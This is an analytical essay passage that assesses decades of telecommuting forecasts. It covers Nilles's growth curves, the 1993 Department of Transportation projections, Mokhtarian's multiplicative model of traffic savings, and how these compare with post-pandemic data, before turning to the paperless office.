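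Toffler was right about the direction of change and that many people would split their week between home and office. He was less successful in predicting who would move. He thought typists and data-entry clerks could perhaps shift most easily, because they needed few meetings. Nilles, writing a few years later, expected managers and professionals to lead. Today's figures support him, since people with graduate degrees work at home far more than people who left education after high school. Toffler also imagined movements demanding that all work that could be done at home should be. Instead, the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, issued a provisional ban on working at home because it feared exploitation.

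The idea had confident supporters in business at the time. In Time's *The Computer Moves In*, a vice-president of the Continental Illinois bank, which had tried the electronic cottage with half a dozen workers, said of it, "We're talking when—not if". By the late 1980s Toffler thought events had proved him right. The Los Angeles Times' *New Technology Opens Door for More Workers to Stay at Home* quotes him as telling a home-office conference that the number of home workers was "vastly greater than what we imagined 10 years ago". The article puts the number of people working full time from home at 6 million, or about 5 per cent of workers. Many of them were probably self-employed, and may not have left an office to work at home.

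### Whether managers were the obstacle

Looking back in 2015 on the gap between potential and adoption, Nilles said that "technology was not the limiting factor" and that changes in organizations and management mattered far more. He was already writing in the 1980s that technology and the growing number of information workers were necessary but not sufficient for growth, and that fears might affect it more than the facts did. Managers expected people at home to slack off, and employees expected the boss to forget them at promotion time. Later call-centre studies partly bore out the employees' fear.

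By Nilles's figures at the time, nearly half of the American labour force, about 50 million people, handled information for a living, but only about two dozen companies and agencies had tried telecommuting. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 people were telecommuting outside formal programmes. Individual managers were responsible for nearly all the company trials, and where a trial had stalled, he found that its manager had left.

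His best evidence was F International, a British software company that employed several hundred part-time programmers, nearly all working at home. It had been growing for 20 years, mostly without sophisticated home terminals. So some office work could move home with little more than a telephone and the post, if the company was organized around it. But programming suits working at home better than most work does, because one person can write a piece of a program alone for days.

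Most employers had reasons besides prejudice not to adopt telecommuting. Kraemer and King list several that would have led a sensible manager in 1982 to do nothing. Employees paid for their own commuting, so the firm gained little by reducing it, and the benefits of saved fuel and cleaner air went to society. To let one person work remotely, the firm might have to buy terminals for everyone who dealt with that person and replace much of its paper with electronic files. The roads already existed, but a communications network able to carry all this did not, and nobody had worked out what one would cost. Kraemer and King called the neglect of costs, and of the time that adoption would take, a major weakness of most studies in the field.

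Higher productivity would have given employers their own reason to adopt telecommuting, and managers in the early trials reported gains, though without reliable measurements. Two of the figures that Kraemer and King quote are around 10 per cent. One enthusiast expected 200 to 300 per cent, and his forecast may be the source of the 200 per cent claim that Salomon later tried and failed to trace.

Nilles's explanation therefore fits the 2010s, when equipment was cheap and home working still rare, better than the 1970s. In 1974 a terminal was expensive, and a manager who refused to buy one for a clerk's home may have been right that it wasn't worth the money. Kraemer and King thought that substantial substitution might depend on active government policy, which they considered unlikely. Governments eventually caused it by closing offices during a pandemic, but Kraemer and King had in mind fuel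 taxes, research grants and demonstration projects.

### Those who could and those who did

Economists used the method again in 2020, when governments needed to know how many people could keep working under lockdown. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of what each occupation involves. They ruled out occupations that involve, for example, working outdoors every day or operating vehicles. By their count, people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely at home. The surveys were a large improvement on the academy's coefficients because people who did the work answered them.

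A later figure for 2024–25, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*, looks almost identical. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the bureau counts workers rather than whole jobs, and a worker who can do only some tasks at home may still report being able to work at home. The bureau's *29 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* (2019) gives an older figure, and the bureau also runs a separate monthly count of people who actually telework.

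| Wage and salary workers | Share |
|---|---|
| Could work at home, 2017–18 | 28.8% |
| Did so at least sometimes, 2017–18 | 24.8% |
| Could work at home, 2024–25 | 36.9% |
| Worked at home for pay in the survey week (one recent month) | 20.7% |
| Did so for all their hours that week | 9.4% |

Before the pandemic, then, 86 per cent of the people who could work at home sometimes did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about a fifth of those who did were doing only unpaid work there, such as finishing a report in the evening. In 2019 people worked only about 7 per cent of full paid days at home. People were already using the potential to work at home, but the job count did not show how seldom they did so.

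Since the pandemic, monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics suggest that a little over half of those who could work at home do so in a given week, and about a quarter do so for all their hours. In the 1980s Nilles expected that a decade later probably fewer than 10 per cent of telecommuters would work at home full time. That fits California in 1991, where telecommuters averaged 1.2 days a week, but it is too low for today, when roughly a third of full-time employees who work at home never go in to the workplace.

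### What a count of jobs can predict

A count of suitable jobs should at least set an upper limit on working from home, and over long periods it has. But estimates of that limit can change. The share of workers who said they could work at home rose by 8 percentage points in seven years, although the tasks that most people do at work cannot have changed that much. More likely, workers and employers learned during lockdown that some jobs could be done at home after all, and better software helped. An estimate based on asking people therefore reflects some of the habits and permissions it is meant to exclude. Counting tasks, as Dingel and Neiman did, reduces this problem.

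In May 2020 Americans worked 61 per cent of paid full days at home, far above the estimated ceiling of 37 per cent of jobs. This was partly because millions of waiters, shop assistants and others who could not do their jobs from home had stopped working, so they were no longer counted in the total.

Counting the jobs that could be done from home does not help predict when people will start doing them there. Between 2019 and 2021 the share of people working mainly from home tripled, while the mix of jobs, and therefore the count, stayed much the same. This is why the potential for home working could go unused for decades and then come into use within weeks.

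A count of the jobs that could be done from home is more useful for predicting who will start working from home once the barriers fall. In the monthly figures, 3.9 per cent of workers in hotels and restaurants teleworked, against 21.8 per cent in public administration. Someone with a list of occupations could have guessed that order in 1969. But before the pandemic, while the barriers still stood, an industry's potential for home working was only weakly linked to its actual home working, so even a perfect list would have been a poor guide in 2015 to which offices were half empty.

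## Forecasts that extended a growth curve

By the late 1980s, enough Americans were telecommuting for market research firms to count them, so forecasters no longer had to start from lists of occupations. They could measure how fast the number was growing, assume a level at which it would stop, and extend the growth curve to that level.

### How the curve works

The usual choice is the logistic curve:

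y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y(t) is the number of telecommuters in year t. L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. k is the growth rate while telecommuters are still few, and a k of 0.2 means growth of about 22 per cent a year. t₀ is the year in which the number reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. Changing t₀ shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape.

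The curve bends because the number of telecommuters added each year is roughly k × y × (1 − y/L), where y is the current number, L is the ceiling and k is a constant that sets the growth rate. Growth speeds up at first because each new telecommuter shows colleagues and managers how it is done. The term in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. It starts close to 1, falls to one half at the midpoint, and approaches zero as y nears L.

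The ceiling has almost no effect on the numbers at the start of the curve, so early data are almost no help in estimating it. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that S-curves often fit past data very well but forecast badly until the data run past the midpoint. The table below starts from 2 million telecommuters in 1992, sets k at 0.2 and changes only the ceiling.

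| Ceiling | 1992 | 1997 | 2002 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2.0m | 4.6m | 9.0m | 17m |
| 60 million | 2.0m | 5.1m | 12.2m | 39m |
| None | 2.0m | 5.4m | 14.8m | 109m |

The three rows differ by less than a million people in 1997, a gap too small for the surveys of the time to detect reliably. By 2012 the highest figure is more than six times the lowest.

Both ceilings had supporters in the early 1990s. PlannersWeb's *Telecommuting* suggested that telecommuters might ultimately hold 15 to 20 million jobs. Nilles thought telecommuting would level off at 60 to 70 per cent of information workers. The upper figure is about 60 million people, based on the American government's forecast of the number of information workers in 2002.

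### The government's forecast for 2002

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transportation Implications of Telecommuting* (1993), which Congress had ordered, contains the main official forecast of this kind. It estimated that there were 2 million telecommuters in 1992 and forecast 7.5 to 15 million for 2002, or 5.2 to 10.4 per cent of the labour force. Telecommuters would average three or four days a week, up from one or two, and about half would work at telework centres. The department counted employees who avoided, shortened or shifted a commute by working elsewhere during normal business hours, but not the self-employed, contract workers or people catching up on work in the evening.

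The upper figure came from Nilles. In 1991 he had drawn a curve that rose exponentially in the early 1990s, then in roughly a straight line until about 2010, and flattened towards 2030. It rose from 2 million in 1992 to 15 million in 2002, or 22 per cent a year. The department thought that a decade of such growth "could be unrealistic", so it halved his numbers to get a lower bound. The National Academy of Engineering had done much the same with its coefficients in 1969, and the department's halving had no better basis. The lower forecast grows by 9 per cent a year until 1997 and by 19 per cent a year after that, an odd acceleration that results only from the way the halving was done.

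Nilles meant 15 million as his central forecast, not an upper bound. By the department's account, he used a survey from 1985 and 1986 to estimate 15 million for 2002 in the nominal case and 30.4 million if acceptance was high. The official range therefore ran from half of one consultant's central forecast to all of it, so it wasn't an independent check on the enthusiasts, though a federal range looks like one. Nilles's firm, JALA International, sells advice on setting up telework programmes. That doesn't make his numbers wrong, and he had warned that definitive forecasts were impossible so early in the growth of telecommuting.

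In August 1993, four months after the federal study, DBR & Associates told state officials in *Telecommuting in Texas* (1993) that by 2000 "an estimated 15 million people will be telecommuting". This forecast kept only the upper end of the federal range and set the date two years earlier.

To show that such rapid growth was possible, the department pointed to the personal computer. American workplaces had just over 1 million of them in 1981 and 20 million in 1988. It also cited mobile phones, local computer networks and the internet. All of these were already spreading fast when the department chose them. Home banking, which Forester had called a flop the year before, would have been a less encouraging comparison. A firm can also put a computer on one desk without changing how it manages its staff. The department partly acknowledged this when it wrote that telecommuting involved broader changes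 and was not directly comparable.

A second weakness was that the early data came from early adopters. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if later adopters behave differently, even a perfect count of the early ones cannot predict what they will do. In 1991, 77 per cent of American telecommuters worked for organizations with fewer than 100 employees. Companies with more than 1,000 employees had 45 per cent of the labour force but only 4 per cent of the telecommuters. Nilles and the department were therefore mostly extending growth in small firms, where a person could arrange to telecommute by asking the boss.

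If the 22 per cent growth had continued for a second decade, there would have been about 110 million telecommuters in 2012, well above the roughly 86 million information workers whom the department expected in 2002. By 2015 telecommuters would have outnumbered workers of all kinds. Nobody forecast this, because everybody assumed a ceiling, so any forecast beyond the first ten years depended almost entirely on that assumption. The department put the number of potential telecommuters at 57.6 million and expected growth to slow only when a large portion of them were telecommuting. The number of telecommuters actually levelled off in the late 1990s at around 10 or 11 million, less than a fifth of the potential.

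### Right about people, wrong about days

| | 1992 estimate | Forecast for 2002 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommuters | 2 million | 7.5–15 million | 8.3 million (2000) |
| Share of labour force | 1.6% | 5.2–10.4% | about 6% (2000) |
| Share using telework centres | 1% | 50% | almost none |
| Days a week | 1–2 | 3–4 | about 1.2 |

The department correctly forecast growth, which was easy to predict, and its range for the number of telecommuters also held up. The closest match to its definition comes from a survey that Nilles himself ran in 2000, from which Mokhtarian and colleagues calculate that 8.3 million of the telecommuters were employees. If that number was the same in 2002, the lower bound's error was 0.13 times that of a no-change baseline. The upper bound, which came from Nilles's curve, had an error 1.06 times the baseline's, slightly worse than assuming no growth. Including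 contract workers, whom the department excluded, lowers the upper bound's ratio to 0.57.

Other counts lead to conflicting verdicts on the forecast. Mokhtarian and colleagues put the share of the workforce who telecommuted at least once a month at 10 to 12 per cent in 1998, which would mean that telecommuting had reached the upper bound four years early. Datamation reported a telework trade association's count of 23.5 million for 2003, which is far above the range. In the government's labour force survey for 2001, only 3.4 million employees worked at home at least once a week under a formal arrangement to be paid for it, which is far below the range.

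The department's forecast that telecommuters would average three or four days a week by 2002 was plainly wrong. Mokhtarian and colleagues cite an average of 1.2 days across eight studies. Other studies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, in places as far apart as the Netherlands and Australia, found between 0.9 and 1.4 days and showed no upward trend. The department's own survey data showed at the time that most telecommuters did so only part of the time. It wrote that this pattern would probably last for the next five to ten years, which is hard to reconcile with its forecast.

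The department needed the total number of days telecommuted each week to estimate traffic. The middle of its forecast, 11.25 million people at 3.5 days each, comes to about 39 million days. The outcome was about 10 million if 8.3 million people telecommuted for 1.2 days each. A 1999 government housing survey gives nearly 19 million, from 5.6 million people at a little over three days each, although many of them also worked for themselves. The baseline, which assumes no change, is 3 million days and was closer than the forecast to both counts. The forecast's error was 4.2 times the baseline's on the lower count and 1.3 times on the higher.

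### The empty telework centres

The department's error about telecommuting days came partly from its error about telework centres. It expected people at centres to telecommute more often than people at home, perhaps nearly full time, so forecasting that half of all telecommuters would use centres raised its estimate of the average number of days.

The department forecast, to a tenth of a per cent, that the share of telecommuters using centres would rise in a straight line from 1.0 per cent in 1992 to 50.3 per cent in 2002. Applied to its own range for total telecommuters, the 2002 share meant 3.8 to 7.5 million people. Mokhtarian and colleagues thought the United States probably had only hundreds of centre users. Even the 1992 share, equal to 20,000 people, looks far too high by comparison.

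It was reasonable to expect telecommuting centres to grow. They offered company and good equipment, and the department thought managers used to seeing their staff would find centres less threatening than working from home. Data from a Californian trial suggested that half of the state employees who could telecommute had jobs suited only to a centre. Congress had voted to set up at least three.

Few workers used the centres. In 1996 Mokhtarian, who was directing 12 centres across California, found that occupancy averaged about 17 per cent at those that had been open for more than six months. This average leaves out the centres that had already closed, so the true record was worse. Many closed when their heavily subsidized trial period ended, and some closed sooner. Two centres, in Concord and San Jose, opened in September 1993 for a one-year demonstration and closed the following February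 because so few people used them.

A centre required the employer to pay for a second office, and the employee still had to travel to it. The original advantage of neighbourhood centres was a shared terminal, but that advantage had nearly gone by 1993. The department reported evidence against its own forecast but did not use it. It observed that falling prices had made equipment a minor cost for people working at home, while cost remained a significant obstacle to centres.

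### Forecasts from firms with something to sell

Much of the evidence for rapid growth came from LINK Resources, a New York market research firm that also estimated sales of home-office products. Mokhtarian reported in Access Magazine in 1993 that LINK estimated there were 3.9 million salaried telecommuters in 1992 and believed the number was growing by about 20 per cent a year.

LINK's surveys covered about 2,500 households, but the 1991 estimate was based on only 176 telecommuters. With so few, chance alone can move the total by about 15 per cent in either direction, so one year's growth of 20 per cent could be mostly noise. The definition of a telecommuter mattered even more, because between 1990 and 1992 LINK's count of telecommuting employees either doubled or grew more than fivefold, depending on whether it included people who worked at home on a second job. Growth over a longer period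 is better evidence, and the series did rise about fivefold between 1988 and 1997, but forecasters were wrong to treat that rise as a reason to expect another.

The trade association's 2000 survey, which Nilles ran, used a stricter definition than the previous year's and found 16.5 million teleworkers, compared with 19.6 million the year before. The association then applied the new survey's growth rate to the old survey's total to get 23.6 million, and a later document on its website quoted this figure without mentioning the 16.5 million. Mokhtarian and colleagues suggest, in what they call a cynical view, that the sponsors did not want to publicize a lower number than the year before. In *Is Telework Dead?*, Nilles (2001) responded to newspaper reports of stagnation by insisting that his survey showed no stagnation or decline anywhere. Mokhtarian and colleagues estimated that the number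 of telecommuters had been roughly flat since 1997.

A later forecast did worse. In 2009 Forrester's *Telecommuting Will Rise To Include 43% Of US Workers By 2016* estimated that 34 million Americans worked from home at least occasionally and forecast 63 million for 2016. This required growth of about 9 per cent a year, which Forrester expected to come from home broadband, work laptops and secure connections. Forrester sells research on technology markets, and its customers include companies that would profit from such growth. It told readers they could trust the numbers because the survey covered 61,033 consumers. A large sample makes the starting count more precise, but it doesn't support the growth rate.

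The nearest official figure is for 2017–18, when 24.8 per cent of wage and salary workers worked at home at least sometimes. Forrester's starting figure of 34 million was about 23 per cent of the workforce it assumed for 2016. A forecast of no change would therefore have missed by about 2 points, while Forrester's missed by 18. The two surveys defined home working differently, so the exact ratio of these errors means little, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of that size. The 3.3 per cent in The Conference Board's *Teleworking continues to rapidly expand* would be an unfair comparison because it covers only full-time employees who worked mainly from home in 2017.

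### Nilles's ceiling in 2026

Nilles's long-range forecast has held up better than his ten-year forecast. He expected telecommuting to approach saturation around 2030, at 60 to 70 per cent of information workers. If information workers are about 59 per cent of the workforce, as the department expected for 2002, that is 35 to 41 per cent of all workers. In the year to August 2026, 38 per cent of full-time American employees worked at home at least one day a week, so by that count telecommuting reached the level he forecast about four years early. By the government's weekly count, it was still well short in 2025, at 22.4 per cent. The level he forecast is probably somewhat higher than 35 to 41 per cent, because information work has become more common since 2002.

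Nilles's curve wrongly showed telecommuting climbing steadily through the 2000s. Most of the increase came later, in a few weeks, because of a pandemic. Nilles also kept revising the curve. JALA International's *US Telework Forecast* shows a later version, based on the 2000 survey and adjusted for the expected reaction to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. A curve refitted after every survey will always agree with the latest one, so that agreement is no evidence that its forecast is right. The ceiling was a different kind of claim. It was a judgement about how much office work could eventually move, and Nilles made it after nearly twenty years of studying office work.

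Mokhtarian was already looking for another method in 1993. In her Access Magazine article, she argued that a long-range forecast had to account for obstacles to telecommuting, such as unsuitable jobs and unwilling managers, and explain why many people who faced none still went to the office. She and her colleagues were analysing answers from about 800 people to find out.

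## Forecasts that multiplied out each obstacle

Mokhtarian instead broke the forecast into a chain of questions, starting with how many workers can telecommute, how many of those want to, how many of those actually do, and on how many days. The remaining questions are how much driving a day at home saves and how much new driving takes its place. Most of the answers are shares, and the forecast is largely their product, so a critic has to say which share is wrong.

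Mokhtarian (1998), in *A Synthetic Approach to Estimating the Impacts of Telecommuting on Travel*, filled in the chain mostly with Californian data. The first half of her model is

share of workers telecommuting on a given day = A × W × C × F

A is the share of workers who can telecommute, W is the share of those workers who want to, and C is the share of willing and able workers who do. F is the fraction of the working week that they telecommute. Her base case for every million workers follows.

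| Question | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Who can? (A) | 16% | 160,000 people |
| Who wants to? (W) | 50% | 80,000 people |
| Who does? (C) | 76% | 60,800 people |
| How often? (F) | 24%, or 1.2 days in 5 | 14,592 people on a given day |

So 6.1 per cent of workers telecommute, and 1.5 per cent do so on any one day. The first figure is close to the 6 per cent that she and a colleague had earlier estimated for California in 1991. This gives the new estimate some support, though both estimates describe the same state at nearly the same time.

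Multiplying averages is safe only if the factors are unrelated. If one telecommuter has a 10-mile round trip and stays home one day a week, and another has a 50-mile round trip and stays home three days, their averages are 30 miles and two days, which suggests a saving of 60 miles each a week. The true average is 80, because the one with the longer commute stays home more often. Mokhtarian warned of this error, with an example from a study of telework centres. Multiplying averages gave a 12 per cent cut in the users' weekday driving, while counting person by person gave 17 per cent.

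### The people who wanted to but could not

Mokhtarian credited Salomon's questions with prompting much of her thinking. In his 1998 review, Salomon blamed the upward bias of telecommuting forecasts partly on the appeal of the idea and on the interests of those promoting it. He also faulted the forecasters' method, saying they concentrated on how technology was changing and underestimated social factors, which decide whether people adopt it. He proposed starting forecasts from the individual's choice.

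A choice model compares the options open to one person. In the simplest version, U is the advantage of telecommuting over going to work as usual, a weighted sum of things such as the length of the commute and the person's attitudes. The chance that the person telecommutes is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

The chance is 50 per cent if U is 0 and 88 per cent if U is 2. Researchers estimate the weights from surveys. A forecaster can then vary one characteristic, such as commute length, and see how much the average chance changes.

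The formula assumes that a person has both options, but most people did not. *Modeling the Choice of Telecommuting 2* (Mokhtarian and Salomon, 1996) analysed questionnaires from 628 employees of the City of San Diego. Of these, 88 per cent wanted to telecommute from home at least some of the time, but only 13 per cent did. Fifty-seven per cent of the sample wanted to but faced at least one of three barriers: a manager who would not allow it, an unsuitable job, or never having heard of telecommuting. Managers were a barrier for 51 per cent of the sample, jobs for 44 per cent and lack of awareness for only 4 per cent. Of the 203 people who faced none of these barriers, only 68 telecommuted. Most of the others said they would like to, but milder obstacles, such as doubts about their self-discipline, could still deter them.

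The sample made telecommuting look more popular and more feasible than it was. The city had run a telecommuting programme since 1990, and the researchers picked departments that already had telecommuters or whose work suited it. More than half of the employees did not return the fourteen-page questionnaire, and those with no interest in telecommuting were probably the least likely to return it. Of the 101 people who said they telecommuted, 29 also reported a barrier that should have made it impossible. After rereading the questionnaires, the researchers reclassified 19 people as non-telecommuters. Mokhtarian's values for A, W and C, the first three links in her chain, come from this survey after corrections for such bias, so they depend heavily on answers from the staff of one city government.

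A forecaster who had only asked these people whether they wanted to telecommute would have overestimated telecommuting nearly sevenfold. The most common barrier in the survey was the need for a manager's consent, which can change much faster than the content of a job.

### From days at home to miles

The second half of the chain turns telecommuting days into driving:

share of driving saved = (days telecommuted per week × a × D) ÷ total miles driven per week

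D is the round-trip distance to work, and a is the share of telecommuting days that eliminate a car journey. Mokhtarian put a at 72 per cent because, on about 18 of every 100 telecommuting days, the person would not have driven alone to work anyway, and on another 10 the person still drives in. She put D at 47 miles because the telecommuters in the trials lived unusually far from work.

Each telecommuting day therefore saves about 34 miles. Among a million workers, the 14,592 who telecommute on a given day save 493,793 miles, or 2.47 million over a five-day week. She assumed 1.22 licensed drivers per worker, each driving 189 miles a week, for a weekly total of 230.6 million miles. The saving is 1.07 per cent of that total, which the published article gives as at most 1 per cent.

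New driving then reduces the saving. Mokhtarian entered zero for extra errands by telecommuters, because four studies showed no change on average. She also entered zero for telecommuters moving further from work. A simple model of where people live suggested that they would settle 1.85 miles further out, which would cancel 26 per cent of the saving, but she doubted that people who telecommuted once a week for a year or two would move for that reason. For other drivers filling the space left on the road, she used a government estimate of 50 per cent. She entered zero for trips to meet people prompted by electronic contact, because nobody had an estimate. The net saving came to about 0.5 per cent of household driving.

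She also worked out an undated future case in which 30 per cent of workers could telecommute. The number of telecommuters nearly doubled, but she expected more people with ordinary commutes to take part, so she cut the round trip to 27 miles. The miles saved therefore rose by only 8 per cent before she subtracted new trips. After she allowed for a few more errands, the net saving was 7 per cent smaller than in the base case. She concluded that the effect on traffic would stay roughly flat even if telecommuting grew considerably.

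Whether telecommuting reduced driving in the future case depended on her judgement about moving house. She put that offset at 26 per cent, but the location model gave 43 per cent. Adding the 50 per cent for other drivers and 7 per cent for errands to the model's figure makes just over 100 per cent, so telecommuting would have slightly increased driving.

The chain also allowed for people who stop telecommuting, whom growth curves usually leave out. A household that buys a microwave oven normally keeps one, but in Scientific American's *Now That Travel Can Be Virtual, Will Congestion Virtually Disappear?* (1997), Mokhtarian wrote that about half of those who try telecommuting are likely to give it up within a year or so. The most common reason in the programmes she reviewed was a change of job or duties. Her model already excludes these people through A, W or C, so it needs no separate factor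 for them.

### Thirteen forecasts compared

Tal compared 13 forecasts, made between 1969 and the early 2000s, of how much telecommuting would reduce driving by 2000 or the nearest available date. Later forecasts tended to predict smaller reductions. A linear trend explains 39 per cent of the variation across all 13 forecasts, and 62 per cent without the 1969 forecast. Tal thought the 1969 forecast used data too old to be grouped with the rest.

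Tal connects the decline to the questions that forecasters quantified. The 1969 forecast ignored most obstacles. Forecasters in the late 1970s and 1980s discussed them in words, and those in the 1990s began to quantify them. By his count, only Mokhtarian's 1998 model quantified all ten questions on his list. This is slightly generous, since she entered zero for one of them because she had no estimate.

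Tal counts L. A. Albertson among the early sceptics who offered arguments but no numbers. Albertson concluded in 1977 that telecommunications were unlikely to replace travel. Tal expects the first numerical forecasts of a new policy to be too optimistic, so he advises policymakers to pay attention to such sceptics. All nine modellers he interviewed had prior beliefs about telecommuting, some optimistic and some sceptical.

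Tal compared the forecasts with one another and not with outcomes, so his comparison shows that they fell but not that they became more accurate. Forecasters who went from too optimistic to too pessimistic would produce the same decline. The later forecasts were also easier to get right because they covered shorter periods, and a forecast made in 1998 for 2000 mostly describes conditions that already exist.

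The 13 forecasts are also not independent of each other. The first four used the National Academy of Engineering's coefficients. At least five more, including those of the two federal departments, drew on Nilles's work, and Mokhtarian wrote or co-wrote another three. The remaining one came from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. The decline in the forecasts therefore largely reflects a change in whose method was used.

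### Traffic forecasts before the pandemic

People hoped that telecommunications would reduce traffic long before telecommuting existed. Mokhtarian found this hope in a 1914 supplement to Scientific American. Arthur D. Little's 1991 study was one of the boldest later versions, which calculated the benefits of replacing 10 to 20 per cent of travel with telecommunications of all kinds.

The federal forecasts of traffic were much lower. The Department of Transportation expected telecommuting to save between 17.6 and 35.1 billion miles of driving in 2002, or 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of passenger mileage, but it left out any new traffic. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy, Emissions, and Social Consequences of Telecommuting* (1994) warned that new traffic might replace about half of the miles saved. When some commuters stay home, roads flow better, and people who had been avoiding the congestion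 start to drive. Planners call these suppressed trips latent demand.

In the department's main scenario for 2010, telecommuting removed 10.3 per cent of driving in the cities it modelled, but total driving fell by only 4.7 per cent. Varying the strength of latent demand moved the net reduction between 3.8 and 5.6 per cent. The department still expected cities to avoid building 7,300 to 11,200 lane-miles of major road. These estimates assumed 29.1 million telecommuters in 2010, most of them at home about three days a week, or nearly a fifth of all working days. Even in 2019 Americans worked only about 7 per cent of full days at home, so the estimates could not be tested in 2010 at the level of telecommuting they assumed.

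Choo, Mokhtarian and Salomon (2002), in *Impacts of Home-Based Telecommuting on Vehicle-Miles Traveled*, looked for telecommuting's effect on driving in national data. They first accounted for changes in driving from 1966 to 1999 using the economy, fuel prices and other ordinary causes, then checked whether the unexplained part moved with the number of telecommuters between 1988 and 1998. Their central estimate was a 2.1 per cent cut in driving in 1998, which they did not believe because each telecommuting day would have had to save at least 44 miles. They could be 90 per cent confident, but not 95 per cent, that telecommuting had reduced driving at all.

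Choo, Mokhtarian and Salomon (2005) put telecommuting's effect on American traffic at 0.8 per cent or less. They settled on 0.79 per cent as a reasonable upper bound, using Mokhtarian's chain, which multiplies 15.7 million telecommuters by a 27-mile round trip, the 76 per cent of that mileage driven alone, 1.2 days a week and 50 weeks a year. The result is 19.3 billion miles, out of 2,428 billion driven. The best-known measurement of the effect therefore rests partly on the multiplicative model, and the national statistics are too weak to contradict it. The 11 years of telecommuting data also came from the market research series that counted many informal part-timers.

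The accuracy of the Department of Transportation's forecast of the saving depends on who is counted as a telecommuter. If the true saving was 0.8 per cent, the forecast's lower bound was nearly right. Its error was about a fifth of that from assuming no change from the 0.2 per cent the department had estimated for 1992. If only the 8.3 million employees in Nilles's 2000 survey count, the same multiplication gives a saving of about 0.4 per cent. The lower bound's error is then about 1.3 times that of the no-change assumption, and the upper bound's is much larger. In either case, the department correctly forecast that the saving would grow. Arthur D. Little's figure was more than ten times too high for the 1990s.

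The small effect could still be good value. Choo and colleagues informally compared telecommuting with public transport and found that telecommuting cost the public sector far less for a similar cut in driving.

### Several shares moved at once

Mokhtarian's estimates fit the 1990s well but were too low for later years. In her future scenario, 2.7 per cent of workers telecommuted on a given day. The United States passed that level before the pandemic, although the 7 per cent figure for 2019 includes self-employed people, whom she left out.

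Current values from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show which links changed. The bureau's surveys don't separate wanting to work at home from doing it, so the table combines W and C. They also don't report how many days people work at home, so the last column assumes that people who split their week spend half of it at home.

| Factor | Base case, 1990s | Mokhtarian's future case | Latest figures |
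|---|---|---|---|
| Able to work at home (A) | 16% | 30% | 37% |
| Share of those who do (W × C) | 38% | 38% | 56% |
| Share of their week at home (F) | 24% | 24% | 73% |
| Share of all working time at home | 1.5% | 2.7% | 15% |

The share of workers able to work at home grew by a factor of 2.3, the share of those workers who do so grew by a factor of 1.5, and the time they spend at home tripled. Multiplied together, these increases give about ten times the base case. The total is as high as 26 per cent in other surveys, so some of the latest shares may be too low. The increase in time spent at home is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the bureau counts only people who worked at home in the survey week and so misses those who do so least often.

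Mokhtarian came fairly close on the factor she expected to change. She held the wish to telecommute constant because it depended mostly on psychology, and the frequency (F) constant because the trials showed no trend. Both assumptions were reasonable given the evidence in 1998. But if F had stayed at 24 per cent, with the other two shares at today's levels, people would spend only 5 per cent of working time at home.

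The shares described people whose employers expected them in the office. That expectation affected whether employees dared to ask to work from home, whether managers agreed, and how many days they allowed. When offices closed in 2020, all three changed together. The forecasts multiplied a separate factor for each obstacle and didn't account for a cause that several obstacles shared. Multiplication magnifies this mistake, because if three factors each rise by half, their product more than triples.

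A forecaster in 1998 could have reached today's total by entering high values for every factor, but the data gave no reason to do so. Mokhtarian had tried something similar in 1996, when she calculated that if 25 to 35 per cent of the workforce telecommuted, with all else unchanged, fuel savings would reach only 2 to 3 per cent. The share of people who now work at home each week is roughly the share in her calculation, but they do so on many more days than she assumed.

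### Driving since 2019

The pandemic finally produced enough home working to test the traffic forecasts. In Mokhtarian's future case, each percentage-point rise in the share of working days spent at home cuts household driving by about 0.38 per cent. That share has risen by 8 to 19 points since 2019, depending on the survey. By her arithmetic, the rise should have cut household driving by 3 to 7 per cent before counting new trips, and by 1 to 3 per cent after counting them.

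Americans drove about 2 per cent more in 2025 than in 2019, although the share of people working mainly from home had more than doubled. Total driving in the United States fell by 11 per cent in 2020 and partly recovered in 2021, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). Much of the fall was due to other activities stopping too. Transportational's *Vehicle miles traveled are back. The pattern underneath has changed* gives 3.26 trillion miles for 2019 and 3.28 trillion for 2024, the first year above the 2019 level. The Federal Highway Administration's *Moving 12-Month Total Vehicle Miles Traveled* (2026) shows 3.32 trillion for 2025 and 3.34 trillion for the year to April 2026. *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026) shows that driving in the first half of 2026 was 0.8 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025.

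Home working may still have saved some driving, because traffic would probably have grown without it. TRIP puts the growth between 2015 and 2025 at 7 per cent, and roughly 5 points of that came before 2019. If driving had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have been about 5 per cent higher in 2025 than it was. That gap is large enough to include the saving that Mokhtarian's chain implies. The evidence is weak, though, because four years is a short period for establishing a trend, and fuel prices, population and the economy also affect driving.

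The mix of trips has changed in a way consistent with the Department of Energy's warning. A 2026 Government Accountability Office review, as summarized by Transportational, found fewer commuting trips and more trips of other kinds. Forty-nine per cent of regional planning agencies in large communities, and 30 per cent in medium-sized ones, reported fewer commuting trips in 2024 than in 2019. The department was probably right that new traffic would replace much of what telecommuting saved, but these figures don't show whether it replaced half, as the department estimated, or nearly all. They also don't separate telecommuters' own errands from trips by other drivers using the freed road space.

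Mokhtarian's forecast that telecommuting's effect on traffic would stay flat has probably failed by her own arithmetic, because people now work at home much more often than she allowed for. She also told planners not to expect telecommuting to remove the need for new road capacity, and that advice has held up better. American roads now carry more traffic than they did before the largest increase in home working on record.

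## The paperless office

Telecommuting saved less driving than its promoters hoped, partly because people made other trips in place of the commute. Similarly, computers took over much of the work that offices had done on paper, but they also made paper documents easier to produce, and Americans' use of paper kept rising until about 2000.

### Who predicted it, and for when

The idea of a paperless office is older than the desktop computer. New Scientist's *This Week 50 Years Ago* (2007) describes a 1957 article that imagined an electronic office and suggested that technology would make paper obsolete.

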